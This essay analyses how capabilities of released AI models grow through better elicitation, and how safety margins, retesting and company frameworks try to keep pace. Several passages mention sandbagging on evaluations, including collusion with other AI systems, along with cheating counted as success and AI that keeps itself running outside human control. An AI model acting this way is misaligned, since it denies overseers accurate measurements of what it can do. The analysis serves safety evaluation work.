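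The rise won't be the same for every actor. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models what happens when a developer restricts a model or publishes its weights. Publication adds little for actors who would soon have found a substitute. If a model is worth *q* to an actor who would have an adequate substitute by a given date with probability *a*, publication adds *q*(1 − *a*) to the actor's expected ability by then.

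In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43. After one year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have one, so publication at the start would add 39% of *q* for the average adversary and 50% for the average defender. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get the model, would gain nearly all of *q*.

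The same calculation applies to an elicitation technique. A state agency with its own engineers may already have something as good, so it gains little when a scaffold becomes public. A small criminal group could gain a great deal, and so could a hospital with one security specialist. Total harm could rise or fall, depending on how many people are in each group and what they do. Commey similarly finds that each of four policies for releasing models is best under some assumptions.

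Whether anyone can reverse the rise depends on how the model was released. If a dangerous technique works on a hosted model, the provider can watch for it, block it or withdraw the model. OpenAI paused access to its long-task model after internal use revealed failures. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Any technique discovered later will work on every copy, including copies with the safeguards removed, so the model's usable ability can keep rising for years after its developer stops working on it.

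A provider can only partly revoke access to a hosted model, since attackers may steal the model, buy access through a reseller or switch to a competitor's model. Danger can also fall when access is permanent. If defenders repair the weaknesses that a hacking scaffold looks for, the scaffold becomes less useful even though everyone still has it. This works better for software, where a fix can reach many machines quickly, than for biology.

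Some developers try to measure usable ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one whose tests account for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. This is a sensible target, but the ecosystem changes, so the result applies to the date of the test. The same paper gave that developer only 25% for describing how it accounts for post-training enhancements.

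### "Users find the gains bit by bit"

A more hopeful argument is that gains after release usually make progress smoother, because many people experiment with a released model and find small improvements, such as a slightly better prompt or a useful tool. If a single scaffold closes a fourfold gap, usable ability jumps fourfold at once, but if eight equal improvements close it over a year, each adds only about 19%. The developer can also treat each improvement that becomes public as a warning that more may follow.

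*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a general reason to expect small steps. It argues, about the arrival of very powerful AI, that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If many people are competing and the worse version is nearly as useful, someone will make it first. If the same holds for elicitation, a scaffold that quadruples a model's time horizon will usually come after a clumsier one that doubles it. Where thousands of companies want better AI agents, there should be few large, easy gains left to find.

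*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Christiano's disagreement with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates an exception to gradual progress with a company that forgets to have a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious for years. Yudkowsky points to a real leap, from chimpanzees to humans, whose brains are biologically similar but whose abilities are vastly different. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could change abruptly as a side effect, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful.

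Christiano's reply also shows where elicitation could still produce jumps. Companies compete hard to get better code out of a model, and the small gains that METR found from new coding scaffolds are consistent with that. Almost nobody competes openly to make models better at helping with biological weapons, because the people most able to do it have no commercial reason to, and laws and safeguards discourage others. Competition therefore gives less assurance that better elicitation won't cause a jump in some of the most dangerous abilities.

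Hacking falls somewhere in between, because security companies have a legitimate reason to bring out this ability in models. Curl began receiving a flood of good AI-assisted bug reports before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which fits the idea that people discover abilities piecemeal. Security companies publish their successes to attract customers, but a criminal who finds a better technique has good reason to keep it secret, so others get no warning until it causes harm.

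Tools that improve gradually can also be adopted suddenly. A hacking framework can combine improvements that many people made over months, and a new user gets them all at once. The NCSC named six such frameworks, of which Artex was attracting the most attention. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

### The debate over an AI overhang

The more of a model's ability remains untapped, the further its usable ability can still jump. In 2025, AI safety researchers argued online about how much untapped ability there was, which they called "overhang". The researcher who started the debate claimed that companies were building new models faster than anyone could explore the existing ones. By the time a test showed that a model had reached a danger threshold, its untapped abilities might already be far past that threshold. Usable ability might keep rising even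 during a pause in training, because people would keep finding better ways to use the models they had.

Several people who replied accepted that models had untapped ability but doubted it had grown. One thought it had stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning to draw out much of what a model can do. Models might still underperform on messy real-world work, where success is hard to check. But testers could get a rough upper bound on their ability there by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well on that work as on the kinds of task it trained on.

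Another participant said that reasoning models had revealed a gap in post-training, and that developers had left a good deal of ability unused until they learned to train models to reason at length. Nobody could say how much unused ability remained after that. The case for a large overhang is therefore stronger for the past than for the present, though few people recognised its size at the time.

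A stronger objection was that current models have no substantial overhang. They fail to fix difficult bugs, for example, because they don't understand unfamiliar code, and a better scaffold can only partly make up for that. One participant suggested asking whether the best possible elicitation could bring the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier up to the level of today's. Running old models under new protocols in this way is a good test.

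Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. The researcher who thought the overhang was stable had guessed that far larger computing budgets might be worth 6 to 12 months of progress but would be impractically expensive. AISI's larger token budget for hacking tasks was worth about that much, but almost any attacker could afford it.

The steeper trend at that budget also suggests that AISI's small-budget scores had been falling further behind what the models could do. The overhang could still have been stable, because it is measured against developers' best elicitation, which can keep up with the models even when a fixed test doesn't. Nobody can directly measure how far even the best elicitation falls short of the ideal.

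One participant argued that this hidden gap may grow, because today's elicitation methods would probably fail on sufficiently advanced systems, perhaps gradually rather than all at once. Untapped ability could then build up without any sign that a model was deliberately holding back. This is speculative, but a bound that relies on known methods can't rule it out.

### What iterative alignment needs from each quantity

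Iterative alignment can still work despite a jump in measured ability if the jump comes early enough. In the invented example, test scores jumped five months before the gang got the scaffold. The jump was false, because the model had not changed, but it gave defenders five months' warning. If the testers had learned of the scaffold from the gang's attacks, defenders would have had no warning. Keeping measured ability ahead of what attackers can use therefore matters more than whether it rises smoothly.

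Warnings also have to come early enough for people to act on them. Commey considers a developer that gives a model to selected defenders before releasing it publicly. The head start works only if defenders deploy their protection before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute for the model. On Commey's assumptions, if defenders need six months on average to deploy, adversaries need an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, and the developer waits six months, a defender has about a 52% chance of being ready in time. Doubling the wait to a year raises that chance to 64%, while halving the defenders' average deployment time instead raises it to 74%. If defenders still need six months on average, no wait can raise the chance above 68%, because adversaries may find a substitute first.

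When failures cause harm, the early ones need to be small enough to survive and visible enough to study. The attacks the NCSC described come fairly close. They are noisy and easy to detect, and the agency says good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. But it also warns that future frameworks may be stealthier, and an organisation that ignores the present attacks will learn nothing from them.

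People need to be able to reduce a model's usable ability after a mistake. Developers can do this with a hosted model, but with an open-weight model people can only use the lessons of a failure to improve the next model and society's defences. Underlying ability is harder to manage because nobody observes it directly. It needs to stay close enough to usable ability that one new technique can't move attackers up several levels at once.

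Smooth growth in underlying ability may therefore be little comfort. Gradual progress is safer only if people see it early enough to prepare. If tests miss three doublings and a new scaffold reveals them together, defenders have to deal with all three at once. Rerunning the old models later may show a smooth curve, but by then defenders have lost the months they could have used to prepare for each doubling.

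People can overlook even visible progress if every step is small. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, suggests that researchers are more likely to stop and examine a single clear threshold, such as switching on a particle collider. When abilities grow slowly, researchers may take each step without carefully weighing the risk.

Smooth growth has a practical advantage even when people discover it late. Weaker models with milder versions of the same ability probably still exist, and researchers can test them with the new technique to find failures they missed. They can use what they learn to make the next model safer, though attackers may already be using the current one by then.

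## Can safety margins and repeat testing cover gains made after release?

A developer can prepare for later elicitation gains by keeping a safety margin below the capability threshold and by regularly retesting released models with the newest prompts, tools and scaffolds. Together, these measures work well when gains come gradually and the developer still controls the model. They protect much less against a single large, unexpected gain, and once the weights are public, nobody can recall the model if a retest shows that it is dangerous.

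### How large the margin has to be

Suppose better elicitation doubles a released model's time horizon every *K* months, and the developer retests it every *R* months. Just before a retest, the horizon could be 2^(*R*/*K*) times the last measured one. The threshold therefore has to exceed the measured horizon by at least that factor:

margin ≥ 2^(*R*/*K*)

If *K* is 15 and *R* is 6, the margin is about 1.3. With a threshold of 8 hours, the developer could release a model measured at 6 hours without stronger safeguards. If testing and adding safeguards take another *A* months, the exponent becomes (*R* + *A*)/*K*.

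| Speed of elicitation gains | Retest every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 15 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| The same, with 3 months to test and respond | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Horizon doubles every 5 months | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.3 |

These values of *K* are invented, and there is no good estimate of the real one. Most experiments measure what a single improvement adds, not how quickly improvements accumulate on one released model.

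The formula also assumes steady gains. A sevenfold rise, like the one AISI found on hacking tasks with a larger token budget, equals about three and a half years of gains at *K* = 15. More frequent retests would reduce the factor of 1.3 for steady gains but not the factor of 7 for a sudden rise. To cover both, the developer would need a margin of about 9, and the longest horizon a model could have and still be released without stronger safeguards would fall from 6 hours to 52 minutes.

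### When a retest misses the danger

A retest helps only if it detects that the AI model has crossed the threshold. Bova and colleagues' model of testing assigns a detection rate *k* to each level of danger. If *k* is the same at every level, measured danger stays about 1/*k* below true danger. The chance of never detecting a crossing is e^(−*kd*), where *d* is the distance from the threshold to the top of the danger scale.

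They compare a strong set of tests with a weak one, using a scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold of 5. Their results correspond to detection rates of about 2 and 0.5. True danger rises by one level per time step.

| | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay in detecting a crossing | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Chance of missing it altogether | Almost zero | Just under 10% |
| The same chance if the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | 40% |

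If the threshold lies above the level where good testing stops, even the strong set misses the crossing more than 80% of the time.

The average delay can be misleading because it counts only the crossings that the tests detect. When the weak set loses its harder tests, its average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because it now misses many crossings that it would have caught late. An evaluator who tracked only the delays could think the testing had improved.

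A developer also needs a larger margin if retests can miss a crossing. If each retest independently has a 50% chance of detecting one, the developer has to allow for five retests to be at least 95% sure of detecting it. At six-month intervals that takes 30 months, so with *K* = 15 the margin rises from 1.3 to 4. Even that may be too small if, as Bova and colleagues assume, an unchanged test keeps giving the same result, because then only new tests would help. They recommend building tests for much greater dangers alongside tests for the level that models have reached. Their detection rates are illustrative, so their model shows how weak testing causes errors but not how large the errors are in practice.

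### METR's adjustment for later gains

METR's 2024 example protocol, for models that could do serious harm on their own, adjusts the score for gains that testers haven't yet found. It sorts tasks into levels, and the tasks in each level are about four times as long as those in the level below. Testers add the average success rates for all the levels to get *L*, and the time horizon is 4^*L*/60 hours. A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and zero above them, has an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours.

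On this scale, a margin of 1.3 is only 0.2 of a level, so a better scaffold could erase it by raising the model's success rate at just one level from 50% to 70%.

Testers raise the score before comparing it with a threshold, to allow for further training or some number of months of elicitation. The allowance depends on the decision; for example, a developer about to publish a model's weights has to consider what other people's fine-tuning might add. METR didn't feel able to defend a general rule for turning scores into safeguards. It offered only a very conservative bound, that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in effective training compute.

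Leading models have since passed that bound, and METR now argues from trends. In late 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks, with a plausible range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then resampled past results many times to project how far OpenAI's models might advance in six months. From near the top of the range of projections, it took a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon.

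METR was looking for two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can keep itself running outside human control. It thought even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for either. AI agents also tend to do worse on messy real work than on METR's tests, which adds an informal safety margin.

The projection covers new models, but the same allowance could also cover later gains on the existing one. An unexpected sevenfold gain would raise the measured horizon to about 19 hours, just under 20. If that gain came on top of six months of fast progress, the horizon would be about 94 hours.

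METR had some evidence against such a surprise. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any earlier evaluation, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. OpenAI's Codex scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's, with a horizon of less than an hour. Scoring decisions had a larger effect. The horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks, and to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating as success.

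OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR accepted this and several other statements without verifying them. If OpenAI had been wrong about its own tools, METR might have had no way to find out. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report.

Outsiders may soon be able to check more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR and three other organisations work in a secure environment on the company's premises, with rules for talking to employees. The pilot's stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it may not cover claims about elicitation.

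### What company frameworks promise

Anthropic once had a numerical safety margin but dropped it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the earlier method included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below each threshold, and it required tests every three months. The buffer was measured in training compute rather than time horizon, so by Davidson and colleagues' estimates, one good post-training enhancement could have used up nearly all of it.

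Anthropic's October 2024 review of the policy's first year found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as step-by-step prompting or picking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). In one area of risk, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic said its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. The latest round of tests finished three days late, but the extra time let the teams improve their elicitation. Anthropic therefore lengthened the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work.

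That may have been a good trade. With *K* = 15, going from three months to six raises the required margin by about 15%. If the extra time lets testers uncover more than that, the slower schedule is safer. But the extra three months won't help if testers spend them repeating the same weak tests.

Under the 2024 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, testers were to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how further research would affect scores. The May 2025 version let a model go without stronger safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026, sets no numerical margin and prescribes no elicitation method. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety and commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months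 covering all its publicly deployed models.

Anthropic also promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither rule specifically addresses a new scaffold that makes a released model more dangerous to the public, so analysis of that danger might have to wait for the next regular report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

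OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows the value of testing again before release. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, *Path to Astra* concluded that it did, and OpenAI still had time to strengthen its safeguards before release. OpenAI describes this level as what the model can do "with the right tools and access", so a test without good tools could miss it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was by then revising the framework that contains the threshold.

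*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' written commitments, including three that bear directly on this problem.

| Commitment | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation thorough enough to match attackers | OpenAI 90%; Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| Tests at set intervals | Anthropic 100%; Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
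| Allowance for post-training enhancements | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or below |

Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its policy and don't apply to the 2026 rewrite. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months to check for gains from fine-tuning and tools, as the margin formula requires. Google DeepMind left itself more discretion, saying its safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". But it scored 50% for tracking changes outside the model, such as the falling cost of elicitation, while ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

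The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may test more carefully or less carefully than it promises. The wording matters more now that laws refer to it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give regulators a framework that meets set risk-management criteria. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. These rules make promises more credible, but because vague promises are harder to break, they also give companies a reason to avoid specific numbers.

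### Why nobody can stand in for every user

Redwood Research argues that elicitation can put an upper bound on risk only if the testers can do at least as much with the model as the people they stand in for. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably both more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. The developer can then treat the team's results as a rough upper bound on what those terrorists could do.

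The comparison holds only while conditions stay the same. After an open release, researchers everywhere can improve scaffolds and fine-tuning methods and publish the results, and no testing team can represent that whole community. Suppose each group has a 0.1% chance each month of discovering a technique that greatly increases a model's abilities. A single testing team will almost certainly not find one in a given month, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent groups will.

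Redwood recommends forecasting gains made after release and retesting as elicitation methods improve. Testers can read the same published research as attackers, so they don't need to invent every new method themselves. A team that adopts each new method promptly can stay ahead of lone attackers, though perhaps not of a well-funded group that keeps its methods secret.

Repeat testing works only while the developer keeps the model secure on its own servers and can restrict it after a bad result. With an open-weight model, the first safety margin has to cover gains made for as long as the model is useful to attackers. Over three years at *K* = 15, that requires a margin of a factor of 5.3, before any allowance for surprises. The period may be shorter if better open models soon replace this one, but the replacements would need margins too. OpenAI used worst-case fine-tuning on gpt-oss to try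 to find some of these gains before release.

Testers also have to allow for sandbagging. They can train the model on some dangerous tasks and measure it on others. Redwood explains that this works if a model that holds back on the test tasks would also hold back on the training tasks, and if training corrects this. With ten tasks split evenly, the only task about colluding with other AI systems might end up in the test half. Training would then not correct a model that held back only on that task.

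Training a model on human examples can cause a different problem, because the model's best approach may differ from a human's. Redwood notes that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training the agents to copy the experts could make them perform worse. A safety margin can cover a small shortfall in performance, but testers may not know how large the shortfall is.

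### The price of a large margin

A margin wide enough to cover unexpectedly large gains will also lead to restrictions on many harmless models. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking, a 1.3-fold margin triggers stronger safeguards about two months earlier, and a ninefold margin triggers them 15 months earlier. During those 15 months, every new model would carry restrictions that it might not need.

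The drawbacks of a wide safety margin depend on the restrictions it triggers. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. Filters can also block legitimate work, as they seem to have done after Claude Fable 5's re-release. These drawbacks are much smaller than those of banning a useful model, so a wide margin is easier to justify when crossing it triggers monitoring than when it blocks release.

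Developers can also respond to a crossed threshold with more testing. METR's 2024 protocol sets a deliberately low first threshold and says a developer whose model crosses it should often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. A harmless model would then face a delay instead of permanent restrictions. But METR warns that developers would be under intense pressure to design the new tests to give the result they want, so it asks for independent experts to review them.

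If a developer withholds a model, it doesn't have to guess what the public might get the model to do. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic announced such a pause on November 30 so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. A pause gives testers time to find surprises while the developer can still act on them, but it delays the benefits of the new models to the public. It also doesn't address gains made on models already released.

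### When testers can stop

Testers often have access that users lack. Developers can give them a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, let them read the model's private reasoning or allow them to fine-tune it. But there are far more users, and they have more time. METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, while people may use a released model for years. Testers' better access can make up for some of that difference.

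Testing cannot show that elicitation has reached its maximum, so testers need a rule for stopping. Under METR's protocol, the question is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. A developer could check this by giving the model to a new team for a week. If that team raises the horizon by more than the safety margin, the original test was not good enough.

METR also sets a minimum computing budget of twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task, so longer tasks have a higher minimum. For an eight-hour task at $100 an hour, the minimum is $1,600.

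Both rules help guard against ordinary mistakes. But METR's stopping test by definition can't catch a discovery that nobody could have predicted, and that discovery may be the one that raises a model's abilities sevenfold. Developers therefore need a separate allowance for surprises, but there is too little evidence to say how large it should be.
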